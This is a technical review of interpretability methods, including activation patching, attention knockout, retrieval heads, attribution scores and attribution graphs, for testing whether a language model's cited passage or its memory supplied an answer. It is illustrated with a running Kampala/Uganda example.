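| Kampala is the capital of Zambia. | The country | Whether the passage concerns the country in the question |
| Lusaka is the capital of Zambia. | Both | Either of these, without separating them |

Swapping only the capital is the best test of whether the model uses the stated fact. Both versions mention Uganda, so whatever the name "Uganda" triggers in the model's memory should be much the same in both runs and largely cancel out. When the whole sentence changes, a high score is ambiguous. The patched component might carry the name "Kampala" from the passage, or it might only signal that the passage is about Uganda, which then triggers recall of the capital from the weights. Van Dort and Heuss compared relevant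 and irrelevant documents, so their contrast has this ambiguity where the answer is concerned. (They applied patching mainly to the citation marker.)

The second contrast in the table tests whether the model answers "Kampala" simply because a city name appears near the question, regardless of what the passage says about it. The altered passage keeps the name but says Kampala is the capital of Zambia. If the preference for "Kampala" stays the same, the name alone, or memory, may have been enough to produce it.

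Swapping in "Gulu" also adds a rival answer, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher copies a head's corrupted output into the clean run and the logit difference falls from 4 to 1. The head may have stopped supporting "Kampala", or it may have started supporting "Gulu". Only the first would show that the head contributed to the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the individual answers as well as their difference. Because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, it would also help to compare "Kampala" with a third city that appears in neither passage.

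### Tracing memory in Fakepedia

In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to use patching to tell whether an answer came from context or from memory. They built Fakepedia, a collection of model-generated paragraphs that contradict well-known facts, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If a model given that paragraph answered "Rome", they called the answer grounded, and they called any other answer, such as "Paris", ungrounded.

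Monea and colleagues patched GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They masked the subject of the fact with special non-word tokens, then restored activations from the clean run at one token position at a time, across all layers at once. When an answer was ungrounded, restoring the MLP outputs at the last token of the subject had a large effect. This agrees with other evidence that MLP layers retrieve stored facts at that position. When an answer was grounded, no single component stood out, and the researchers concluded that grounding is a more distributed process.

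Monea and colleagues then trained a classifier on 18 measurements from these traces, using 4,000 GPT2-XL answers divided equally between the two kinds. It identified the kind of answer correctly in 92.8 percent of held-out cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, the labels came from prompts in which the text and the model's memory gave different answers. They did not test the classifier on prompts where both give the same answer, which is the case that matters most for correct citations. They also warn that its accuracy may not carry over to other kinds of prompt.

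The choice of contrast may explain part of the result. Masking "Eiffel Tower" removes the cue for recalling a stored fact but leaves the word "Rome" in the paragraph. The experiment was therefore better suited to tracing how the model recalls a location from memory than how it uses the location stated in the paragraph. It also restored all layers together, which would hide the contribution of a few attention heads.

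### Separate circuits for passages and memory

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for individual heads. They searched three open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3) for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a particular behavior. They looked for one circuit that the model uses when it answers from the supplied text and another that it uses when it answers from memory.

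The experiment used 1,000 factual questions, each with a passage written by a larger model. For the context circuit, a similar but false answer replaced the correct one in the passage, such as New York for Seattle as the location of the Space Needle. For the memory circuit, a dash replaced the correct answer, so the passage had nothing useful to copy. In the Uganda example, the two versions would be "Gulu is the capital of Uganda" and "— is the capital of Uganda". The model was instructed to answer only from the passage, so the answers it gave from memory went against its instructions.

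Each of these prompts served as the clean run. The corrupted version changed the subject and answer in the passage, and the subject in the question. Basu and colleagues used path patching to replace one component's direct contribution to the output at the last position with its value from the corrupted run. They scored the component as 1 minus the probability of the original answer after patching, so a score of 0.95 means the probability had fallen to 0.05. They ranked the components by score and patched more and more of them together until the average score was high enough.

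Patching about 10 attention heads was enough for a score above 0.95 for answers from the passage, while answers from memory required more than 30. The MLP layers consistently mattered more for answers from memory, which agrees with Monea and colleagues. One odd exception was Llama-3-8B, where patching the last MLP layer alone gave a score of 0.9 for answers from the passage.

Basu and colleagues report little overlap between the two circuits, but their appendix lists some heads in both. Six of the 14 heads listed for Llama-3-8B's context circuit also appear in its much longer memory list, including the head at the top of that list. Vicuna's two lists share three heads, and Phi-3's share four. A shared head might write whatever answer the model has computed, whether it came from the passage or from memory. Disabling such a head would then change the answer without showing that the passage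 had supplied it.

Several ablations, which disable or alter components to see what the model loses, support the division into two circuits:

- Disabling the context circuit lowered accuracy on three existing question-answering datasets more than disabling a randomly chosen circuit did. Two of the datasets, Natural Questions and HotPotQA, contain ordinary passages, so the circuit also matters when nobody has planted a false answer.
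- A random circuit could not produce the answers. It gave them an average probability of only 0.045 in Vicuna, 0.07 in Phi-3 and 0.081 in Llama-3-8B.
- On the questions that the model had answered from memory, the researchers multiplied the strongest attention to the passage by 10 in the top three attention layers of the context circuit. The model then took its answer from the passage in 92 percent of cases.
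- On the same questions, disabling the top MLP layers of the memory circuit moved 68 percent of the answers to the passage.

The last two results show that changing a small part of the model can make it use the passage instead of its memory. They are weaker evidence of how good the resulting answers are, because the passages in this set had a dash where the answer should have been. They also show what the model does after an intervention, and a model that can be made to use the passage may not have been using it before.

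The accuracy results are the most relevant to correct citations. If disabling the heads that read the passage leads to more wrong answers on ordinary questions, some of the original answers depended on those heads. But an average over a dataset doesn't show which ones. The lost answers may mostly involve facts the model didn't know, while answers it could also have given from memory may have survived.

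### Finding the source with one attention head

Some heads in the context circuit concentrate nearly all their attention on the words of the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues used this to build AttnAttrib, a method for finding the source of an answer. They choose one such head in each model (in Vicuna, head 30 in layer 18). For each token of the answer, the method finds the sentence in the supplied text where that head's attention peaks, then ranks these sentences by the strength of the peak.

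The method needs no extra runs because the model computes the attention while it writes the answer. On several question-answering datasets, it found the correct source more often than did prompting the model for its source, searching for the most similar sentence, or following gradients back to the input. It did worse on questions that require combining several facts. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly included text, fell from 0.59 on one-step questions to 0.43 on five-step questions.

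Basu and colleagues found that when the model answered from memory, the same head still attended strongly to the place in the passage where the answer should have been, even though that place held only a dash and the model gave a different answer. The head's attention therefore shows where the passage addresses the question, whether or not the model uses what is there. For the true Uganda passage, the head would presumably attend to "Kampala" whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. Although Basu and colleagues used causal tests to find the head, later readings of its attention are not causal tests. AttnAttrib can help a reader find the supporting sentence, but it can't establish that the citation is faithful.

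### Dependence on corruption and metric

Patching results can depend considerably on the details of the procedure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the vectors of the key words, and replacing those words with similar ones. In GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times more important for recalling facts than replacement did.

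The paper attributes part of this discrepancy to damage caused by the noise. It uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Certain heads copy the correct name to the output, and in ordinary sentences they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that direct them recovered the full logit difference after word replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The paper recommends replacement where possible, because the model then processes the kind of text it was trained on, but it does not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Masking with special tokens, as Monea and colleagues did, avoids random noise but may also produce unfamiliar activations.

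The choice of words to replace also affects which heads patching finds. Patching found at most one of the three main name-copying heads when the second "John" was replaced, but found all three in almost every variant of the test when the first "John" and "Mary" were changed.

A poor metric can hide an effect. If "Kampala" has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, a component that works against "Kampala" can lower it by at most 0.03, which is easily lost in random variation. The logit difference has no such floor, and both *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and Heimersheim and Nanda favor it. But it can produce false positives, because the corrupted run strongly favors "Gulu". A patch that disrupts the model and makes its predictions more uniform will lower the score of "Gulu" and appear to help "Kampala". Basu and colleagues used probability and worked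 in the opposite direction, but disruption would also raise a component's score there by lowering the probability of the original answer.

### Patching part of an activation

An activation usually encodes many things at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in it, such as one thought to represent the stated capital. They replace the activation's component along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching one direction, or several, can create an "interpretability illusion".

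Patching an activation along a single direction can give a misleading result. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 in both runs, so it carries no information about the passage, but changing it would change the output. Patching the whole activation changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which doesn't affect the output. Patching only along the diagonal direction, in which both numbers increase equally, does. The clean and corrupted activations differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that part to the corrupted activation gives (0, 1), and the output changes because the second number now has a value it had in neither run.

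A partial patch may legitimately have a larger effect than a full one. If one part of a head's output makes "Kampala" more likely and another part makes it less likely, the two effects offset each other when the whole output is patched. The size of the effect therefore can't show whether a direction is genuine. A researcher can compare the partial patch with the full one and check whether the patched values ever occur when the model processes ordinary text.

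### Approximating thousands of patches

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and many more MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient × (replacement activation − current activation)

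For vectors, this means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The estimate is accurate if the output changes linearly with the activation, but it can be far off otherwise. Suppose the logit difference initially rises by 0.5 for each unit of change in the activation, and the patch changes the activation by 4 units. The estimate is 2, but the true effect might be 3 if the logit difference rises more steeply along the way.

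Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. They correct for this by adding a second term, half the curvature multiplied by the square of the change. In the example, a curvature of 0.125 adds ½ × 0.125 × 4² = 1, which makes the estimate correct. When the change is large, they divide it into several smaller steps and correct each one.

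The error is the average for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task is the one about John and Mary, and the "facts" task is to complete factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
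| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for names in Llama but helps little on the facts task, which is closest to the Uganda example. In Pythia, a single step doubled the error. The facts task replaced a word in the prompt with a random token, which is a harsher change than swapping one capital for another. When Zhang and Wang swapped meaningful names instead, the correction reduced the error by 54 percent in GPT-2 and 59 percent in Pythia-410M.

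Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure the effects of a few components exactly and use the errors in those components' estimates to adjust the estimates for the others. On factual statements, corrections learned from some prompts reduced the error in each head's estimated average effect over other prompts by 75 to 79 percent. For a single prompt, the improvement was at most 26 percent over using the same computing time to check the largest estimates exactly.

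A dispute about one citation concerns a single prompt, so the large improvement in averages is of limited help. Researchers commonly use attribution patching to shortlist components and then patch those exactly. Exact patching removes the error for those components, but it can't recover one that the estimate left out. In one of Zhang and Wang's examples from GPT-2, the head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked only 27th by attribution patching.

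## What do attention heads reveal about use of the passage?

Activation patching requires extra runs of the model, but attention weights are computed as the model writes its answer and take almost no extra computation to read. However, a high attention weight is the weakest internal evidence that the model used the passage. A head may put 90 percent of its attention on "Kampala" in the passage just as the model is about to write "Kampala", but the information it copies may barely affect the answer, or a later layer may cancel it.

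### What an attention weight measures

A head's direct contribution from one position is its attention share multiplied by the effect the value there would have at full attention. For example, a head might give "Kampala" in the passage 0.9 of its attention but read a value that, at full attention, would raise the logit difference between "Kampala" and "Gulu" by only 0.1, so it contributes 0.09. Another head might give the word 0.2 of its attention and read a value worth 5, so it contributes 1. Ranking the two heads by attention would put the one that contributes less first. Even the contribution of 1 might not affect the output, because a later component can subtract the same amount.

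The vector at a token position can also hold information about earlier words. By the middle layers, the vector at the period that ends the passage may contain information from the whole sentence. A head attending to the period could therefore carry "Kampala" forward, even though a plot of its attention would show only punctuation.

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly in recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient-based measures of how much each input mattered, and found that the two were frequently uncorrelated. They also found that very different attention weights could give an equivalent prediction. They argued that if the weights can change that much without affecting the output, they shouldn't be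 treated as an explanation of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on how one defines explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform attention and a measurement of how much the weights varied between training runs. The alternative attention weights did poorly on one of the simpler tests, so their existence did not prove that the learned weights were uninformative. This defends attention as a source of information but leaves open whether any particular weight shows a cause. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raised the more practical objection that researchers already had saliency methods designed to find out which input tokens mattered.

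### Heads that copy from the text

One improvement on raw attention is to look for heads whose attention matches what the model writes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, called these retrieval heads. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answered. For each token the model generated, a head counted as copying if

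- the input token with the largest share of its attention was in the needle, and
- that token was the same as the one being generated.

A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle's tokens that it copied in this sense. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, varying the needle, its position and the length of the text. They set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. Between 3 and 6 percent of heads passed it, while 45 to 73 percent scored zero. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses essentially the same definition.

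The score is a correlation between attention and output, so Wu and colleagues tested the heads by disabling them. With its top 50 heads disabled, roughly 5 percent of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Disabling random heads lowered the results much less. With only the strongest heads disabled, a model might answer that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. With more disabled, it made up a different activity.

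Retrieval heads also mattered for ordinary documents. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct about news articles too recent for it to know. Disabling the heads lowered its F1 score by 9.2 percent in one comparison and 23.1 percent in another. On standard benchmarks where the model answered directly, disabling them made little difference, presumably because it answered from memory.

These experiments are good evidence that retrieval heads deliver information the model lacks. Wu and colleagues chose needles containing answers the model could not give from memory, but the model may already know the answer to the Uganda prompt. If a head attends most strongly to "Kampala" in the passage while the model writes "Kampala", it meets both conditions for copying, even if the word came from parametric memory. A high retrieval score on this prompt would therefore not show that the citation was faithful.

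Averaging over many tests also hides differences between tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying criterion separately at each generation step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. The active heads changed considerably from one token to the next.

Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice, once to find the active heads and once with those heads disabled. Disabling them damaged retrieval far more than disabling a similar number of random heads or heads with high average scores. When they disabled 20 active heads, accuracy fell from 1 to 0, even though other heads with high average scores had begun copying in their place. The comparison somewhat favors the active heads, because the first run selects exactly those that point to the token the model is about to write.

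Their conclusion that the active heads are not simply drawn from a larger fixed pool is less convincing. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. The active heads had a similarity of 0.35 to the 20 heads with the highest average scores, and 0.12 to the top 100. But if only 13 heads are active, their similarity to a list of 100 can't exceed about 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all of them were on the list. The figures are consistent with a pool of about 100 heads, a tenth of the model's heads, with different ones active at different tokens.

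A researcher testing a disputed citation therefore can't rely on a short published list of retrieval heads. A causal test has to disable the heads that are active when the model writes "Kampala" in that prompt.

### Heads that favor the passage or memory

Some heads attend strongly to a statement in the prompt and make the model less likely to repeat it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) identified these heads in *Competition of Mechanisms* with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can complete the sentence with "Google", copied from the prompt, or "Apple", recalled from memory. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts.

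Ortu and colleagues measured each head's part in this by multiplying its output at the last position by the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. This gives the head's direct contribution to the logits for "Google" and "Apple". Several heads in the later layers strongly favored "Google". Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution favoring "Apple".

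Both of these heads attended mainly to "Google" in the prompt and lowered its logit, which made "Apple" more likely relative to "Google". They added little to the logit for "Apple" itself. With both heads disabled, the share of true answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five raised the share to about 50 percent. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30 to about 50 percent.

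More attention to the prompt thus made the model less likely to follow it. Basu and colleagues obtained the opposite effect when they strengthened attention to the passage in their context circuit. The direction of the effect depends on what the head does with the word it attends to. In the true Uganda prompt, a suppressing head might attend strongly to "Kampala" and lower that word's logit, while other components still led the model to answer "Kampala". An attention plot would wrongly suggest that this head had helped supply the answer.

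Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and confirmed the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B, the newer model whose instruction-tuned version van Dort and Heuss used for the Uganda prompt. In this model, only one head stood out as favoring the false statement, and many heads contributed to the true answer. Disabling that head, or strengthening the two that most favored the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent.

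Llama may distribute this work more widely, or the result may be due to the measurement, which captures only what a head adds directly to the logits and misses any effect through later layers. Dotsinski and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

The results also depended heavily on the prompts. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or computing, and many product names contained the answer, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two GPT-2 heads made true answers more common than false ones in only three subject areas. Rewording the unfinished sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?") raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 5 to 50 percent, about as much as changing the heads did. A list of heads compiled from product names may therefore be of little use for a question about a capital city.

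### How attention knockout works

Disabling a whole head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to the passage. Attention knockout is more selective, since it blocks particular positions from attending to others. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the procedure. Applied to the Uganda prompt, it would have these steps:

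1. Run the model normally and record the probability of "Kampala", or its logit difference from "Gulu".
2. Choose the position to block, usually the last one, where the model selects its next word. Choose the positions to hide from it, such as those of the passage, and a group of consecutive layers.
3. In every head of those layers, set the match between the last position and each hidden position to minus infinity before the softmax. Their attention shares become exactly zero, and the shares of the remaining positions grow so that the total is still one.
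4. Measure how far the probability or logit difference falls. Repeat with other groups of layers to find where the information moves.

Blocking a group of layers is necessary because the same information can usually pass between positions at several neighboring layers. Geva and colleagues blocked nine layers at a time in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five at a time in the 28-layer GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Hiding the subject ("Beats Music") from the last position in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Hiding the rest of the statement lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

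None of these prompts contained a passage with the answer, so the experiment shows that recall from memory also depends on attention. Geva and colleagues describe three steps. First, early MLP layers add stored information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about which attribute is needed then moves to the last position in the prompt. Finally, later heads use this information to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

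Knocking out a whole passage is therefore ambiguous in the same way as patching a whole sentence. If "Kampala" becomes less likely, the model might have lost the stated fact, or only the word "Uganda" as a cue for recall. Hiding only the word "Kampala" is a better test of the statement itself.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers in Qwen-based models contribute more to factual recall at the subject's last token than MLP layers do. A researcher therefore can't assume that attention layers supply information from the passage while MLP layers supply it from memory.

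### How information escapes a knockout

Blocking the last position from attending to the passage leaves other routes open. The words after "Kampala" in the passage and the words of the question can attend to it before the model answers. If any of them stores the name, the last position can read it there.

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, make this limitation explicit in a study of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They blocked the answer position from attending to the question in all 36 layers. When the question came just before the answer, this lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it by 0.8. When the question came before the image, blocking it had no measurable effect. They conclude that the answer position was not getting information directly from the question.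 The question's content could still have reached the answer position through the image tokens, which came after the question and had attended to it.

Likewise, the question in a RAG prompt usually sits between the passage and the answer. A null result then shows only that a direct route from the passage to the answer is not necessary. A drop is more informative if hiding an equally long stretch of other text does not cause a similar drop.

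In September 2026, He, Liu and colleagues tested how much the tokens in between contribute in Qwen3-8B (*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*). They put 100 names into five simple prompts, such as "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", and asked the model for the name. They call the other words in the prompt context tokens.

He and colleagues blocked attention after the softmax, whereas Geva and colleagues blocked it before. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the name, 0.3 to the question and 0.1 to everything else. Blocking the name before the softmax raises the other shares to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head also takes more from the question. Setting the name's share to zero after the softmax leaves the others at 0.3 and 0.1. This avoids strengthening other inputs, but the weights then add up to only 0.4, so the head's output may be unlike what later layers normally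 receive.

For the model to copy the name, the last position had to attend to it in two groups of layers, one around layer 20 of 36 and one near the end. Copying still worked when the last position could attend to the name only in the second half of the layers, but never when it could do so only in a window of layers in the first half. This suggests that a knockout confined to early layers could miss the copying entirely.

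He and colleagues then blocked the context tokens from attending to the name but let the last position still attend to it. In three of the prompts, the model generally still identified the person, though often in different words, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". In the other two, it often gave a wrong name or no name, for example answering "Mouse" when asked which of apple, mouse, Nobel and flute was a person's name.

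In those two prompts, the last position attended far less to the name in the late layers than it had before. Restoring that attention by hand brought back almost all the correct answers, so the context tokens had been helping the last position attend to the name. Damaging these tokens can stop the model from using a passage even when the direct route from the passage to the answer is intact.

To test for leakage, He and colleagues reversed the experiment, hiding the name from the last position but letting the context tokens attend to it. Almost all the answers were then wrong, so the context tokens had generally not stored the name in these prompts.

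The one exception was adding a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". This substantially raised the number of correct answers, though most were still wrong. A false description or the vague "a human" helped very little. The description apparently carried some information from the name about who was meant, since "a physicist" alone does not identify a particular physicist.

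In the Uganda passage, the name is followed by "the capital of Uganda", a description of this kind because it is both true of Kampala and closely associated with it. Leakage may be greater there than in most of the prompts He and colleagues tested. It would also be harder to detect, since the description fits only one city. If the model still answered "Kampala" after a knockout, the name could have leaked through the description, or the model could have recalled it from memory. Replacing "Kampala" with "Gulu" would remove that ambiguity, but it would also make the description false, and false descriptions stored little in the experiment. A knockout on the false passage might therefore underestimate the leakage in the true one.

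If a researcher stops all later positions from attending to the passage in every layer, nothing in the passage can affect the answer. This is almost equivalent to deleting the passage, so it has the same weakness when the model can also produce the answer without the passage.

### Turning internal measurements into passage scores

Several methods combine internal measurements into a score for each passage or sentence, which a system could display as a citation. Their reliability depends on what researchers checked them against.

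Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) observe in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that heads differ in how useful their attention is. When a small model answered a question about field goals in a football report, one head attended to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated text. Averaging over all heads would mix useful and useless signals, and earlier work had found such averages accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

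Their method, AT2, learns a weight for each head. If *A*ₕ(*s*) is the attention that head *h* gives to source *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer, then

score(*s*) = θ₁*A*₁(*s*) + θ₂*A*₂(*s*) + … + θₙ*A*ₙ(*s*)

AT2 learns the weights θ by removing random sets of sources from many training examples and measuring how the probability of each original answer changes. It then chooses the weights that best predict those changes. A head can receive a negative weight if its attention is associated with a lower probability of the answer, so AT2 can in principle account for heads that suppress the answer. Once trained, AT2 can score a new answer without removing any sources. It performs about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every answer and runs several times faster.

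In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove one sentence at a time from the context and compare the model's predictions for each token of the answer with and without it. Their method, ARC-JSD, measures the difference as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and at most log 2, for distributions with no overlap. A sentence's score is the sum of these divergences over the answer. Because the divergence measures only the size of a change, a sentence that made "Kampala" less likely could score as high as one that made it more likely.

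To find the components involved, Li and colleagues then convert the output of each head and MLP layer into a distribution over tokens and rank the components by how much removing the top-scoring sentence changes that distribution. A large change shows that the component responds to the sentence, but testing whether the answer depends on that response requires an intervention on the component.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients instead of attention. Its method, MIRAGE, removes all the passages and identifies the answer tokens whose predictions change most. For each of these, it finds the token the model would have predicted without the passages. It then calculates how sensitive the difference in probability between the two tokens is to each word in the passages, and cites the documents containing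 the most influential words.

The three methods have been through quite different checks:

| Method | Basis of the score | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| AT2 | Attention, with learned weights for the heads | Does the score predict the effect of removing sources? |
| ARC-JSD | Change in predictions when one sentence is missing | Is the top sentence one that the dataset marks as supporting the answer? |
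| MIRAGE | Gradients at tokens that depend on the passages | Do human annotators agree that the document supports the answer? |

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, ARC-JSD found the marked sentence about 10.7 percent more often, on average, than the methods Li and colleagues compared it with. MIRAGE matched human judgments in 86.7 percent of cases at its best setting, compared with 84.2 percent for an entailment model with machine translation. These are good results for finding supporting text, but a passage can support an answer that the model took from memory, and citing it would still count as a success in either check. ARC-JSD also ranks the sentences, so the Uganda passage could come first even if removing it barely changed the prediction.

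AT2's check tests causal influence only in the sense of what happens after removal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence that way and train AT2 on removals. If the model can also name the capital of Uganda without the passage, a perfectly accurate AT2 would give the passage a low score, just as deletion does, even if retrieval heads had copied the name from it. If AT2 gave a high score because those heads attended strongly to the passage, the score would count as a mistake. Predicting from the model's internals takes less computation, but AT2 is still predicting the result of a behavioral test.

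MIRAGE has the same difficulty before it computes any gradients. If the model predicts "Kampala" almost as confidently without the passages, MIRAGE is unlikely to select that token as dependent on them. Even if it did, the token preferred without the passages would also be "Kampala", so the difference in probability between the two tokens would be zero whatever the passage contained, and so would its gradient.

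## What do attribution graphs add?

An attribution graph shows how much each word of the prompt and each internal feature contributed to one output token in an unaltered run. For the prompt with the true Uganda passage, it could show contributions from both the passage and parametric memory, even if either would have been enough to produce "Kampala". Deleting the passage can't show this, because in that case the model would still answer "Kampala" from memory. However, the graph describes a simplified copy of the model, and the standard method doesn't explain why an attention head attended to the passage.

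### Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders

A graph is readable only if each of its units does one recognizable thing. Attention heads and MLP layers do many unrelated things, and a single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, therefore replaces the MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to give the same output as an MLP layer. It has many internal units, called features, but uses only a few at a time. Because so few are active at once, many features have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas" or "a sport".

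A transcoder works in two steps:

1. The encoder compares the residual stream at a token position with each feature's encoder vector. If the match is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation. Otherwise the activation is zero.
2. The decoder multiplies each active feature's decoder vector by its activation and adds up the results. The total is an estimate of the MLP layer's output.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the estimates for that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path through a long series of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened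 each other. A similar loop between "Kampala" and "Uganda" would mix the contributions of the passage and the model's memory, and the graph would not show it.

The replacement model is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for transcoders. For an 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original predicted the correct token on them, but with less than 80 percent confidence.

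### How the graph is built

A copy whose output differs from the original's so often can't be used to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's estimate. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. It affects other nodes but has no inputs of its own, so any path traced back to it stops there instead of reaching the prompt.

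They also freeze the attention shares and the normalization factors (the numbers by which the model rescales each vector before passing it to a layer) at their values in the original run. The adjusted copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This doesn't prove that the copy works the same way, since different mechanisms can produce the same output.

Freezing these values makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

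edge(*s* → *t*) = activation of *s* × weight(*s* → *t*)

The weight is how much the target's input rises per unit of the source's activation. It includes every route through the attention heads and the residual stream that doesn't pass through another feature. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the case where each layer has its own transcoder. The source's decoder vector is transformed by the frozen parts of the model, and the weight is the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector.

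Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A "Kampala" feature at that word in the passage has an activation of 4 and a decoder vector of (2, 1). A head at the last position gives the word 0.6 of its attention and transforms (2, 1) into (1, 2), so it delivers 0.6 × (1, 2) = (0.6, 1.2). Normalization divides this by 2, leaving (0.3, 0.6). The target is a "say Kampala" feature, which raises the logit of "Kampala" and has an encoder vector of (1, 2). The weight is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5, so the edge is 4 × 1.5 = 6.

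### Two paths to "Kampala"

Ameisen and colleagues found two parallel paths when the 18-layer model completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". One began at "plays" and "sport" and made sports in general more likely. The other began at "Michael Jordan" and favored basketball over football. Suppressing the features on either path greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had less effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the paths are parallel.

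A graph for the true Uganda passage might contain two paths of this kind:

- **From the passage:** the word "Kampala" activates a "Kampala" feature at that position, and an attention head carries it to the "say Kampala" feature at the last position.
- **From memory:** the word "Uganda" in the question activates a "Uganda" feature, which leads to a feature for the recalled capital and then to "say Kampala".

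The edges into "say Kampala" might have these invented values:

| Source | Edge |
|---|---|
| "Kampala" feature in the passage | 6 |
| Recalled-capital feature | 3 |
| Error node | 1 |

The contributions total 10. If the feature's threshold is 3, it stays active when either path is cut, because 4 remains without the passage and 7 without the recalled capital. The answer is overdetermined, but the graph shows that the passage contributed twice as much as memory in this run.

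These numbers don't predict what would happen if the passage were deleted. The heads would then attend elsewhere, and the recalled-capital feature might become stronger, but the frozen graph includes neither change.

The graph can also distinguish the copying of "Kampala" from any recall prompted by "Uganda" in the same passage. A single score for the passage would combine the two.

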